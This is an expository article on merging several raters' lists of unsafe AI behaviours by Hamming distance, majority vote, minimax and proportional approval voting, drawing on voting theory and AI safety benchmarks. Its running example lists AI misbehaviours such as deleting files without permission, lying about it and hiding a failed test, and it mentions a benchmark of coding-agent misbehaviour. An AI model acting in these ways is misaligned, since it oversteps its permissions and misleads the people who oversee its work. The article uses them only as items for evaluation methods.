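# Combining Several Raters' Lists of Unsafe AI Behaviours with Hamming Distance

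## Flagged sets, Hamming distance and the consensus set

Developers and researchers who want to know which behaviours of an AI system are unsafe usually ask several reviewers, either people or other AI models, to check the same material. The reviewers' lists of unsafe items differ, so someone has to combine them into one. One way is to use the Hamming consensus set, the list that differs from the reviewers' lists in the fewest item-by-item decisions in total. If nothing else restricts the list, it consists of the items that more than half of the reviewers marked, because each item can be decided separately. A project that labels its data by majority vote is therefore using this method, usually without mentioning any distance.

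Most of the theory comes from the study of elections. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the organisers use the ballots to choose a committee. Brams, Kilgour and Sanver (2007), in *A minimax procedure for electing committees*, call the committee with the smallest total Hamming distance to the ballots the minisum outcome. Almost all committee elections with such ballots have used it, according to LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta in *Some Results on Approximating the Minimax Solution in Approval Voting*. The idea also appears in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgements on several propositions, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a class of "distance-based procedures". Hamming distance is named after Richard Hamming, who introduced it in 1950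 in work on error-correcting codes.

In AI safety, the majority label mostly serves as a standard for evaluating something else. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, test coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own) for eleven kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting files without being asked. To choose an AI judge for four of the eleven, they had three annotators label each of 200 agent runs 0 or 1, took the majority label, and compared the candidate judges' answers with it. Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority labels 88.63% of the time on average and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 69.38%, so Gemini became the benchmark's main judge. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, also use human labels as their gold standard, for 236 sampled model responses, and report that their judging method agrees with them 95.34% of the time. In both cases,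 a judge that repeats a mistake in the human labels is scored as correct, so the way those labels were produced affects much more than the few hundred items people labelled.

### Eight behaviours and five raters

A small invented case will make the definitions concrete. A team has collected eight behaviours of an AI assistant and wants a list of the unsafe ones:

1. It deletes files without permission.
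2. It lies about having deleted them.
3. It hides a failed test.
4. It gives a drug dose without a caveat.
5. It repeats a slur when quoting someone.
6. It refuses a harmless request.
7. It swears.
8. It copies a password into a log.

Each item here is a behaviour, but it could also be a response or a test case that somebody has to judge. Five raters, who may be people or AI models, judge the eight items. The items a rater marks as unsafe form that rater's flagged set, which voting theorists would call an approval ballot. R1 flags {1,2,3}, R2 flags {1,2,4} and R3 flags {1,5}. R4 flags freely and marks {1,2,3,4,5,6,7}. R5, a security specialist, flags only {8}.

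A flagged set is easier to compare with another one as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each flagged item:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Distance to {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| R4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| R5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
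| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The Hamming distance between two sets is the number of columns in which their rows differ. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, also write it in terms of the sets themselves:

d(A, B) = |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B|

Here |A| is the number of items in A, and A ∩ B contains the items that are in both A and B. Adding |A| and |B| counts every shared item twice. Shared items are agreements, so the formula subtracts both copies, leaving the number of items that only one of the two raters flagged. For example, R3 flagged two items, R4 flagged seven, and they share items 1 and 5, so the distance is 2 + 7 − 2·2 = 5. This matches their rows, which differ at items 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. R4 and R5 share no items and disagree about all eight behaviours, so their distance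 is 7 + 1 − 0 = 8, the largest possible.

The Hamming consensus set is a set with the smallest total distance to all the flagged sets. In the example it is {1,2}. The last column of the table gives its distance to each rater's flagged set, and the total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 12. The other 255 possible lists all have larger totals. For example, either leaving out item 2 or adding item 3 raises the total to 13.

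The team needs a distance because raters rarely return identical lists, which makes it hard to simply choose the most common one. All five lists in the example differ, and matches are also rare in larger cases. Brams and colleagues studied the 2003 council election of the Game Theory Society, in which 161 members voted on 24 candidates. About 16.8 million different ballots were possible, and only two voters cast the same one. With data like these, "the most common list" is nearly meaningless, but the team can still measure the distance between any two lists.

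The consensus set may be a list that no rater returned. In the example, nobody flagged exactly {1,2}. R1 and R2 each flagged a third behaviour, a different one in each case, and neither is in the consensus set. Voting theorists call this the paradox of multiple elections. It isn't obviously a defect, since most raters flagged each behaviour in the set. But a team that publishes {1,2} as "what our reviewers concluded" is reporting a conclusion that none of them reached.

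### Unflagged items and ties

Every 0 in the table counts as a judgement of "safe". Caragiannis and colleagues state this convention for elections, where a voter approves the candidates in her set and disapproves of all the others. That is reasonable enough for a voter with a short list of names. But a safety reviewer may leave an item unflagged because she examined it and found it harmless, because she never got to it, or because drug doses are outside her field, and the table records a 0 in each case.

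R5 shows how much this can affect the result. Suppose R5, the security specialist, was only looking for leaks and had no opinion on anything else, so the team drops R5 from the count for items 1 to 7. Items 3, 4 and 5 (the hidden test, the drug dose and the slur) now have two flags from four raters. That is exactly half, so each could go on the list or stay off it at the same total distance, and eight different lists tie for first place. Counting R5's zeros had kept all three off the list, even though R5 had no opinion on them.

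The form that raters fill in matters as much as the arithmetic afterwards. The annotators of Do and colleagues marked each run with an explicit 0 or 1, so a 0 there is a judgement. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, instead showed 251 students and ChatGPT-4 short scenarios about biased AI systems in hiring and medical diagnosis, and asked which harms from a fixed menu might follow. For each scenario they kept the harms that at least half of the annotators had picked, which is the Hamming consensus set, though they describe it differently. But nobody could pick more than two harms. A student who saw three had to leave one out, and the count treats that one as rejected. The cap also means that at most four harms can be picked by half of the annotators. Tantalaki and colleagues wanted the most salient harms and a task that wouldn't tire people out, and the cap seems fine for that purpose.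 However, a harm's absence from their merged sets is weak evidence that people thought it unlikely.

A form can also separate the two kinds of silence by offering "can't tell" as an answer. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), the majority of three AI judges determines each label, and the two people who checked a sample of those labels had "can't tell" as a third option. A team that collects such answers can exclude them for that item and take the majority of the remaining raters.

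If an even number of raters judge an item and exactly half flag it, Hamming distance gives no reason to prefer either decision, so ties need a separate rule. Tantalaki and colleagues include tied items in the consensus set. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used ten annotators per item and recorded a 5–5 split as a tie with no label. The majority labels for model responses matched the benchmark's own labels for 82.7% of the responses, but a tie could not count as a match. An odd number of raters prevents ties if they all answer.

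### Lists of any size and lists of a fixed size

So far, the raters' flags have determined the length of the list. This suits a team that wants to know which behaviours are unsafe, because how many there are is part of the question. *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners* (2017) describes such elections as ones where the voting rule determines the committee's size. If no behaviour is flagged by at least half the raters, the Hamming consensus set is empty, which some teams find hard to accept. In that case, Tantalaki and colleagues use the top-ranked harms instead, but this fallback is not part of the Hamming method.

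Other tasks fix the size of the set beforehand. A team may have the budget to run five tests on every new model and want to choose the five from a longer list. Brams and colleagues prove that the set of k items with the smallest total distance is the k items with the most flags. In the example, the best set of five is {1,2,3,4,5}, with a total distance of 15. There is a tie for the best set of three, because items 3, 4 and 5 have two flags each and there is room for only one of them.

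Fixing the size of the set barely changes the procedure, but it changes what a place on the list means. The Game Theory Society had twelve council seats to fill, and only five candidates had the approval of a majority. The other seven seats went to the next most popular candidates, the last of whom had 69 votes out of 161. A fixed size can also exclude a candidate whom most voters approve. In an example on the conference slides of LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta (2006), six voters choose two of five candidates. The two winners have five votes each, and a third candidate with four votes is left out but would have been elected if there were no limit on size. A test set of fixed size is therefore not a verdict on safety, because it may contain items that most raters considered harmless and omit items that most considered dangerous.

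Thiele methods, a family of voting rules, score a committee by how many of its members each voter approved. If the committee's size is not fixed, they always give the highest score to the complete set of candidates, as the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) points out, so they need an added penalty for larger sets. Hamming distance already includes such a penalty, because every listed item adds 1 to the distance for each rater who did not flag it.

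A team may also want to restrict what the list contains, for example by requiring at least one security problem. Only item 8 qualifies, and the closest list that meets this condition is {1,2,8}, with a total distance of 15 instead of 12.

### Four positions

The consensus set depends only on the counts in the bottom row of the table. Ponce, Puerto and colleagues (2018) compute the total distance from those counts alone in *Mathematical Programming formulations for the efficient solution of the k-sum approval voting*. If R3 and R5 had swapped their flagged sets, the security specialist would have flagged the deleted files and the slur, and R3 would have flagged the password, but the counts would be the same and the consensus set would still be {1,2}.

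Defenders of the Hamming consensus set accept this, and hold that every disagreement between the list and a rater should count as one, whichever rater and item it involves. Critics who want to protect outlying raters object that {1,2} differs from R4's judgement on five of the eight items. They prefer a minimax set, which makes the largest Hamming distance to any single rater as small as possible. Others would weight raters by expertise, and think R5's opinion about a password in a log should count for more than R3's. Others would correct for how much each rater flags, arguing that one more flag from R4, who flagged nearly everything, gives the team less information than R5's only flag.

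## The case for counting every disagreement equally

Much of the case for the Hamming consensus set is that a team can find the closest of the 256 possible lists without searching through them. The total distance is the sum of separate totals for each item, and the team can minimise each of these by counting how many raters flagged the item.

### One sum per item

The total distance is the same whether we add up the disagreements item by item or rater by rater. In *Axioms for consensus functions on the n-cube*, Garcia-Martinez, McMorris and colleagues (2016) use this fact to prove that the majority list always has the smallest total distance.

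Take a single item, and suppose that f of the n raters flagged it. If the team lists the item, it disagrees with the n − f raters who left it unflagged. If the team leaves it off, it disagrees with the f raters who flagged it. Listing is therefore cheaper when f is more than half of n. The decision about one item has no effect on the cost of any other, so making the cheaper choice for every item gives the cheapest list overall:

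smallest total distance = sum over all items of min(f, n − f)

In the example, five raters gave the eight behaviours 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 flags. The team lists item 1, disagreeing with one rater, and item 2, disagreeing with two. It leaves off items 3, 4 and 5, disagreeing with two raters on each, and items 6, 7 and 8, disagreeing with one on each. The total is 1+2+2+2+2+1+1+1 = 12 disagreements.

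Each tied item doubles the number of best lists, so t ties give 2^t best lists. Once R5's zeros no longer counted, there were three ties and therefore eight equally good lists.

The formula for the distance between two sets also explains the rule for lists of exactly k items. Adding it up over all the raters gives

total distance = F + nk − 2G

where F is the number of flags on all items and G is the number of flags on the k listed items. The choice of items affects only G, which is why the k most-flagged items are the best choice. For the best five in the example, the formula gives 16 + 25 − 2·13 = 15, as before.

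*Approval-Based Shortlisting* (Lackner and Maly, 2022) studies how groups such as prize juries cut a long list of candidates down to a short one. Lackner and Maly regard arbitrary tie-breaking as unfair and require tied candidates to go in or stay out together. In the example, where items 3, 4 and 5 tie for the last of three places, a team could follow this rule by running two tests or five instead of three. They point out that if the shortlist must have exactly k candidates, choosing the k most approved is, apart from ties, the only method that never passes over a candidate for a less approved one.

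Deciding items separately also gives raters no reason to misreport. Brams and colleagues prove that a rater who wants the published list to be as close as possible to her own flagged set can do no better than flag honestly. Flagging an item she thinks is safe can only help to get that item listed, and it has no effect on the other items. For example, R5 can't get the password item listed by changing any answer about the other seven. Brams and colleagues also show that no other list can be closer to one rater without being further from another. A minimax set can lack both properties. It is also much harder to find. LeGrand and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

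Judging items separately can produce contradictory results when the items are logically connected. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives the standard example, in which three judges hear a contract case. One finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. Another finds a contract but no breach, and the last finds a breach but no contract. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds both, so the majority verdict is "not guilty". The same could happen to a safety team whose list contained "deletes files without permission", "lies about it" and "deletes files and lies about it". The easy remedy is to leave compound behaviours off the form and work them out afterwards from their parts.

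### The most likely list

Defenders use a separate statistical argument to argue that the consensus set is correct, since the points above don't show this. It assumes that each behaviour really is either safe or unsafe, that every rater has the same probability p of judging any behaviour correctly, whether it is safe or unsafe, and that all errors are independent.

Suppose the true list of unsafe items were L. A flagged set at distance d from L would then contain d mistakes. With m items, it would also contain m − d correct judgements, so its probability would be p^(m−d) · (1−p)^d. Multiplying over all n raters, and writing D for the total distance from L, gives

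P(all the flagged sets, if L is true) = p^(nm−D) · (1−p)^D

Each further disagreement replaces a factor p with a factor 1 − p. If p is above one half, this makes the observed flags less probable. The list that makes them most probable, called the maximum-likelihood list, is therefore the one with the smallest D, which is the Hamming consensus set. At 80% accuracy, each extra disagreement divides the probability by four. So {1,2}, with a total distance of 12, makes the observed flags four times as probable as {1} or {1,2,3} does, each with a distance of 13. The team doesn't have to know how accurate its raters are, because any p above one half leads to the same list.

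*Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) presents a more general model, in which each rater has her own hit rate and false-flag rate. If all the raters share one hit rate p, their false-flag rate is 1 − p, and every item is as likely to be unsafe as safe beforehand, the model's formula reduces to a majority vote on each item. A modest departure from these conditions may not change the result. In one of the paper's examples, ten voters have a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-flag rate of 0.4, and five candidates receive 9, 8, 7, 5 and 5 approvals. The most likely list is the first three, the same candidates that a majority vote would select.

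Whether long and short flagged sets should be treated equally also depends on the error model. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) considers the simpler case of a single correct answer and shows that if ballots become less likely as their Hamming distance from the truth grows, the maximum-likelihood rule gives every ballot the same weight, whatever its length. Under that model, each of R4's seven flags should count as much as R5's only flag, but this would not hold if the model used Jaccard distance instead.

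"Most likely" here means maximum likelihood, which ignores how common unsafe behaviours are. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and three of them flag an item, that split is four times as likely for an unsafe item as for a safe one. But if only one behaviour in ten is unsafe, the odds before rating were nine to one against, so the item is still more likely to be safe.

How often would the consensus set be right? Under the same assumptions, a majority of five raters at 80% accuracy gives the correct answer on an item 94.2% of the time:

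10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five raters are right. Getting the complete list right is much harder, because eight majorities have to be correct at once. The probability of that is 0.942⁸, or about 62%. The table gives the same calculation for other panels:

| Raters | One item right, 80% accuracy | All eight right, 80% accuracy | One item right, 60% accuracy | All eight right, 60% accuracy |
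|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 17% | 60.0% | 2% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42% | 64.8% | 3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 62% | 68.3% | 5% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 91% | 75.3% | 10% |

The improvement down each column is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent voters are each right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Similarly, *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) examines which approval rules return the true committee given enough noisy ballots. It finds that such rules can cope with reasonable kinds of noise.

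This is a strong argument for majority labels when raters are 80% accurate. It is far weaker at 60%, where even the majority labels of eleven raters would usually include a mistake somewhere on the list. Below 50%, the majority is less accurate than a single rater. For example, if each of five raters is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. Adding raters who make the same mistakes also improves accuracy much less than the table suggests.

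### Fairness between raters and items

The likelihood argument applies only if there is a fact that the raters can get right or wrong. Such a fact plausibly exists for a password in a log, but less plausibly for swearing or a slur inside a quotation, where reasonable people may want different things from an AI system. In those cases, defenders of majority rule can appeal to fairness instead.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to, given what its members find acceptable. Each voter gives every option a utility, a number for how good she finds it, and accepts the options that reach a cut-off of her own. A threshold rule then lets an option through if at least a fixed share of voters accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions:

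- **Independence of other candidates.** Whether an option passes depends only on which voters accept that option. For the safety team, nobody's opinion of swearing could affect the decision about deleted files.
- **Equality.** If every voter gives two options the same utility, either both pass or neither does.
- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if voters exchange ballots, as R3 and R5 could in the example.
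- **Approval monotonicity.** If an option passes, and one more voter lowers her cut-off just far enough to accept it, it still passes.

The proof starts with very simple elections, in which some voters accept everything and the rest accept nothing. In these elections, x is the smallest number of accepting voters at which some option passes. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which x voters accept the option, and independence means that their views on the other options don't matter either. The option also passes with more than x acceptances, by monotonicity, and fails with fewer, because x is the minimum. Equality then extends the same x to every other option. If nothing ever passes, the rule is a threshold that no option can reach.

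These voters mark what is acceptable, whereas safety raters mark what is unsafe. Either kind of mark is easy to convert into the other. For example, if an option needs acceptance from 90% of five raters, all five must accept it, so a single flag is enough to block it. However, an option that nobody has looked at fails under the voters' system, while an unexamined item on a safety form counts as safe.

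The four conditions don't favour one half over 10% or 90%, but Endriss and colleagues describe a further condition that does. In their setting, a group votes on each claim and on its negation, and the same quota applies to both. With an odd number of raters, majority rule is the only quota rule that always accepts exactly one of the two. If the quota were four out of five, item 2, which three raters flagged, would count as neither unsafe nor safe. With a quota of two, it would count as both. One half is therefore the right threshold for a team that wants to be equally demanding about calling a behaviour unsafe and calling it safe. A team that fears missed dangers more than false alarms may not want that.

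Each rival method violates at least one of Dong and colleagues' conditions. Giving R5's opinion extra weight on security breaks anonymity. Discounting R4's flags because there are seven of them breaks independence, since R4's view of swearing would then affect whether the hidden test goes on the list. Minimax sets also break independence, because a rater's distance from the list depends on everything she flagged.

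How much this counts against the alternatives depends on whether the conditions suit the task. Anonymity is natural when citizens vote, but harder to defend when a team has invited a security specialist because she knows more than the others about passwords. Dong and colleagues also don't treat threshold rules as sufficient. A count of acceptances can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from the strong objections of a united minority, and they develop rules that give such minorities a veto.

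### Majority labels in practice

No AI safety project seems to have adopted the rule under the name of Hamming distance, but majority labels are common. The raters are now often AI models.

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), Young and Moody collected 3,133 prompts from four public benchmarks. Five AI judges decided whether each prompt asked for working code or for information about attacks, and a label needed three of the five votes. All five judges agreed on 69.3% of the prompts. Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon* (2026) extended the collection to 6,675 prompts from eight benchmarks, with a new panel of five judges and the same voting rule. The new panel was unanimous on 76.9% of the prompts. It labelled 4,748 prompts as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for information, and left four undecided.

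With five valid answers to a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least three, so an undecided prompt means that a judge failed to answer. In the larger bank, the only missing answers were 123 refusals from one judge's provider. The other four judges must therefore have split 2–2 on the four undecided prompts, and these splits are also ties under Hamming distance.

Missing answers can also make the three-vote rule stricter than a majority vote among the judges who answered. If two judges fail to answer and the others split 2–1, the Hamming consensus set matches the two who agree, while the three-vote rule leaves the prompt undecided. This may explain why the earlier paper reports no undecided prompts but the later one counts 98 in the same bank, the same as the number of prompts that two judges failed to answer.

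Young and Moody argue that a majority protects the labels against one judge's peculiarities, and the results from the larger bank support them. Its judges labelled anything from 60.6% to 73.7% of the prompts as requests for code, so the total from a single judge could have varied by 13 percentage points depending on which one was chosen. The labels were also stable across the two panels, which agreed on 94.45% of the prompts they shared and on 97.62% of those on which both reached a decision. The panels were not fully separate, although Young and Moody describe them as having no judge in common. Their own lists show that Qwen3-Coder-Next sat on both and that GLM-5.1 replaced its predecessor, GLM-5.

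Stable labels can still be wrong, and neither panel's labels had a human baseline. The judges were also separating requests for programs from requests for explanations, not deciding what is safe. Both categories contain harmful requests, and telling the two apart is probably easier than judging harm. The banks are good evidence that majority labelling works smoothly on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it identifies unsafe behaviour.

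*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* reports that the two human annotators matched the AI judges' majority on every answer they labelled. It also repeats its main comparison using each judge's labels alone. One of the models tested warned more often when the accompanying picture showed a dangerous scene. The increase was 10.0 percentage points under the majority labels and 9.3 to 14.7 points under the individual judges' labels, so the finding doesn't depend on how the labels were combined.

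Some projects use a majority vote only as a filter. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with AI companions, three models screened 43,851 conversations, and the 8,666 that at least two of them flagged went on to three more models. People then reviewed 2,295 conversations, chosen from those that at least four of the six models had flagged. This saves people a lot of work, but a conversation that only one of the first three models recognised as dangerous never reached a person.

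The choice of rule matters little when raters nearly always agree. In Li and colleagues' study, the three experts were unanimous on 97.88% of the 236 responses, so the majority vote decided only about five. The rest would have received the same label whether the rule required one, two or three flags.

Majority vote decided far more of the labels in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of a safety patch for fine-tuned models. Three AI judges labelled 275,966 outputs and were unanimous on only 22.4% of them. The study prefers the majority label to a single judge's label, and to a rule that lets any one vote decide. But pairs of judges agreed on only 53.5%, 36.2% and 49.0% of outputs, rates too low for the judges to have had only two labels to choose from. These rates imply that all three judges gave different answers on about 6% of the outputs. With no majority in those cases, the label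 was settled by a fixed order of priority among the judges.

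## The case for protecting raters far from the majority

A list with the smallest total distance can still be very far from some raters' lists. If three of five raters return identical lists, their list is the Hamming consensus set, even if the other two disagree with it about every item. Critics of the method think a good list should leave nobody that far away, especially if the outvoted raters share a concern that the others lack.

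### Minimising the largest distance

Brams and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy, the minimax set, whose largest distance to any rater's list is as small as possible. They linked it to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as it can.

In the running example, R4 and R5 disagree about all eight behaviours. Whatever the team decides about an item, it agrees with exactly one of them, so the distances from any list to R4 and to R5 add up to 8. At least one of the two distances must therefore be 4 or more. The consensus set {1,2} has a maximum of 5, and adding the hidden failed test brings it down to 4:

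| List | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | Largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| {1,2,5} | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| {1,6,7} | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 |

The list {1,2,3} adds only one disagreement to the total, which seems acceptable. But it is one of 25 minimax sets, and some of the others are strange. {1,6,7} includes swearing and the refusal of a harmless request, which only R4 flagged, and leaves out lying about deleted files. It ties with {1,2,3} because only the largest distance counts. Brams and colleagues raise the possibility of breaking such ties by total distance, which would leave {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5}.

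All three of those lists are closer to R4 than {1,2} is, but they are further from R5, the security specialist, whose distance rises from 3 to 4. All three also omit the password. R5 was never the farthest rater, because someone who flags a single item can't be very far from a short list. Minimax protects a rater whose whole set of flagged items is far from the others' sets, but it may do nothing for a rater with one unusual concern, who is probably the person most people have in mind when they worry about ignored minorities.

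The original procedure also gives outliers less influence than the plain version. Brams and colleagues multiply each rater's distance by a weight equal to 1 divided by the sum of her distances to the other raters. If several raters return the same list, their weights add up. In the example, R1 and R2 each have a weight of 1/13, R3 has 1/14, R5 has 1/19 and R4 has 1/21. The weights break the tie, because {1,2,5} alone has the smallest weighted maximum. Most later work uses plain distances.

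The choice between the two methods can change who wins. Brams and colleagues recalculated the Game Theory Society election with their weighted procedure, and four of the twelve winners changed. One of the new winners had come last of 24 candidates, with 31 votes out of 161. Leaving this candidate out would have put some voters at a greater weighted distance from the council. Without a fixed size, the minimax council would have had eight members instead of five, including the candidates who came 9th, 11th, 13th and 15th.

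### How much one rater can change

The obvious worry is that a single odd ballot can decide the result. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (Sivarajan, 2016) gives an example in which 1,000 voters choose two of four candidates, A1, A2, B1 and B2. The first 998 approve A1 and A2, the 999th approves A1 and B2, and the 1,000th approves B1 and B2. The natural choice, {A1,A2}, is at distance 4 from the last voter, while {A1,B2} is at most 2 from every voter. {A1,B2} therefore beats {A1,A2} under minimax, and A2 loses a seat despite 998 approvals. Two other pairs also have a maximum distance of 2, but {A1,B2} has the smallest total distance. Without the last ballot, {A1,A2} would have tied for first place.

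Small panels can be just as sensitive. In a case adapted from Brams and colleagues' example of eleven voters and five candidates, ten raters each flag a different three of five behaviours, and the eleventh flags nothing. Every behaviour has six flags out of eleven, so the Hamming consensus set contains all five. It is at distance 2 from each of the first ten raters and 5 from the eleventh. The minimax set is empty, at distance 3 from each of the first ten and 0 from the eleventh. Without the eleventh rater, the minimax set would contain all five behaviours, so one person who flagged nothing, perhaps because she never did the work, changes the result from all five to none. Brams and colleagues concede that with such an isolated dissenter it may be better to go with the large majority.

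There is also some evidence that single outliers matter less in large elections. One member of the Game Theory Society approved all 24 candidates, and removing that ballot would have changed neither minimax council. However, that analysis used weights that reduce the pull of such a ballot. Sivarajan expects that with plain distances, a large electorate will produce ties. If a million voters elect two of ten candidates, then for each of the 45 possible pairs there will probably be a voter who opposes both members. All 45 pairs then have the same maximum distance, so the procedure can't choose between them.

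A compromise is to count several distant raters instead of only the most distant. Ponce and colleagues study rules that minimise the sum of the k largest distances. Setting k = 1 gives a minimax set, and setting k to the number of raters gives the Hamming consensus set. In the election with 1,000 voters, {A1,A2} is at distance 4 from one voter, 2 from another and 0 from the rest, so its k largest distances add up to at most 6. Every other pair is at distance 2 or more from at least 999 voters, so its k largest distances add up to at least 2k for any k up to 999. At k = 3 the best of these pairs ties with {A1,A2}, and from k = 4 onwards {A1,A2} wins and A2 regains the seat. In the example with five raters, {1,2} is among the best lists at k = 2 and is the only best list from k = 4.

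Sivarajan's own compromise raises every distance to a power p before adding them, so that large distances count for more. He recommends a p of 2 or 3. For the five raters, squaring the distances gives totals of 40 for the consensus set {1,2} and 41 for {1,2,5}, so the consensus set is chosen because its total is smaller. Cubing them gives 162 and 145, so {1,2,5} is chosen instead. Neither p nor k has an obviously correct value, and a team that sets either one after seeing the flags is more or less choosing the list.

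Ponce and colleagues also discuss the opposite policy, which minimises the sum of the smallest distances and ignores the farthest raters as outliers. If the team can ignore one of its five raters, it should drop R4, and {1} and {1,2} tie as the best lists for the others. Ignoring one or two raters is easy because the team can repeat the count with each rater or pair left out. But Dey, Misra and Narahari (2015) show in *On Choosing Committees Based on Approval Votes in the Presence of Outliers* that, in general, even finding the smallest total distance becomes intractable when outliers are allowed.

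### Finding a minimax set

With eight behaviours, a computer can check all 256 possible lists. Each further behaviour doubles that number, so 60 behaviours allow more than 10¹⁸ lists. Ponce and colleagues note that their rules are NP-hard to compute for every k below the number of raters, as minimax is.

It is much easier to find a list that is nearly as good. For lists of exactly k items, LeGrand and colleagues take any one rater's flagged set and add or remove as few items as possible until it has k. If the best list of this size is at most M from every rater, adjusting the chosen rater's set takes at most M changes. Her original set is at most M from the best list, which is at most M from any other rater, so the adjusted set is within 3M of everybody. Caragiannis and colleagues improved the factor from 3 to 2. *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (Byrka and Sornat, 2014) shows how to get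 it as close to 1 as one likes, though the running time grows as the factor approaches 1. The method tries every group of raters of a certain small size, follows the group wherever its members agree, with small corrections to keep the list at k items, and optimises the remaining decisions. *Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues, 2016) gives a faster method of this kind.

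This need not stop a safety team, because Ponce and colleagues found exact solutions for randomly generated elections with 200 voters and 60 candidates. These took 50 seconds on average and an hour and a half at most. Elections in which a coin flip decided every approval were harder, and the largest they solved had 150 voters.

A more serious drawback may be that a rater can gain by not reporting something she considers unsafe. Brams and colleagues give an example with four raters. One flags only item 1, another flags items 1 and 2, and two flag items 1 and 3. The weighted minimax set is {1,3}, which is at distance 2 from the rater who flagged item 2. If she leaves out item 2, {1} ties with {1,3}, and {1} is only 1 away from her real opinion. Brams and colleagues doubt that this would happen often, because she would need to know what everybody else was going to flag.

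### Choosing a fixed number of tests

A different kind of neglect can occur when a team can run only a fixed number of tests. Suppose the limit is three. Five reviewers of coding agents all flag three test cases about deleted files, F1, F2 and F3, and three reviewers with medical training flag two test cases about drug doses, D1 and D2. Each file test has five flags and each drug test has three, so the set with the smallest total distance is {F1,F2,F3}. This set includes neither drug test, although three of the eight reviewers flagged both.

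Proportional approval voting, one of the Thiele methods, spreads the choice more evenly. A rater gives a set of tests a credit of 1 for the first test in it that she flagged, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The set with the most credit wins:

| Tests | Credit from the five | Credit from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 9.17 | 0 | 9.17 |
| F1, F2, D1 | 5 × (1 + 1/2) = 7.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10.5 |
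| F1, D1, D2 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × (1 + 1/2) = 4.5 | 9.5 |

A third file test would add 5/3 of credit and a first drug test would add 3, so the team runs two file tests and one drug test. This seems right for a test set, since the team would probably learn less from a third test of file deletion than from a first test of drug doses.

Sivarajan gives a larger example of the same problem. Of 1,000 voters choosing two candidates, 500 approve A1 and A2, 350 approve B1 and B2, and the other 150 approve one from each pair. A1 and A2 have the most approvals, but electing them would leave 35% of voters with neither of their choices. Electing A1 and B1 would give 98% of all voters at least one. Sivarajan's method picks {A1,B1} with p at 2 or 3. Proportional approval voting picks it too, giving it a credit of 1,030 against 900 for {A1,A2}.

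Minimax also distributes places among groups, but regardless of their size. Electowiki's *Minimax approval* describes an election for six seats in which 100 voters approve A, B and C, another 100 approve D, E and F, and one voter approves G, H and I. Proportional approval voting elects A to F. Minimax gives each group two seats, so the lone voter gets as many seats as each group of 100. A team that wants to protect groups of reviewers without giving a third of its tests to one reviewer with unusual views should prefer proportional approval voting.

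Reviewers may also want to keep out certain tests, for example ones they think are misleading. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) extends proportional rules to ballots that contain vetoes as well as approvals. A group can use up its influence vetoing a candidate whom nobody supports, and then have too little left to elect the candidate it wants. The paper proposes changes to the rules that remove such wasted vetoes.

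### A veto for minorities

Proportional approval voting can't be used to decide which behaviours are unsafe, because it requires a fixed number of places to fill. Dong and colleagues instead give minorities a veto over that decision. Their idea goes back to the economist Hervé Moulin, who proposed in 1981 that a group of voters should be able to block a share of the candidates proportional to the group's size. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) credits him with proving that at least one candidate always remains unblocked.

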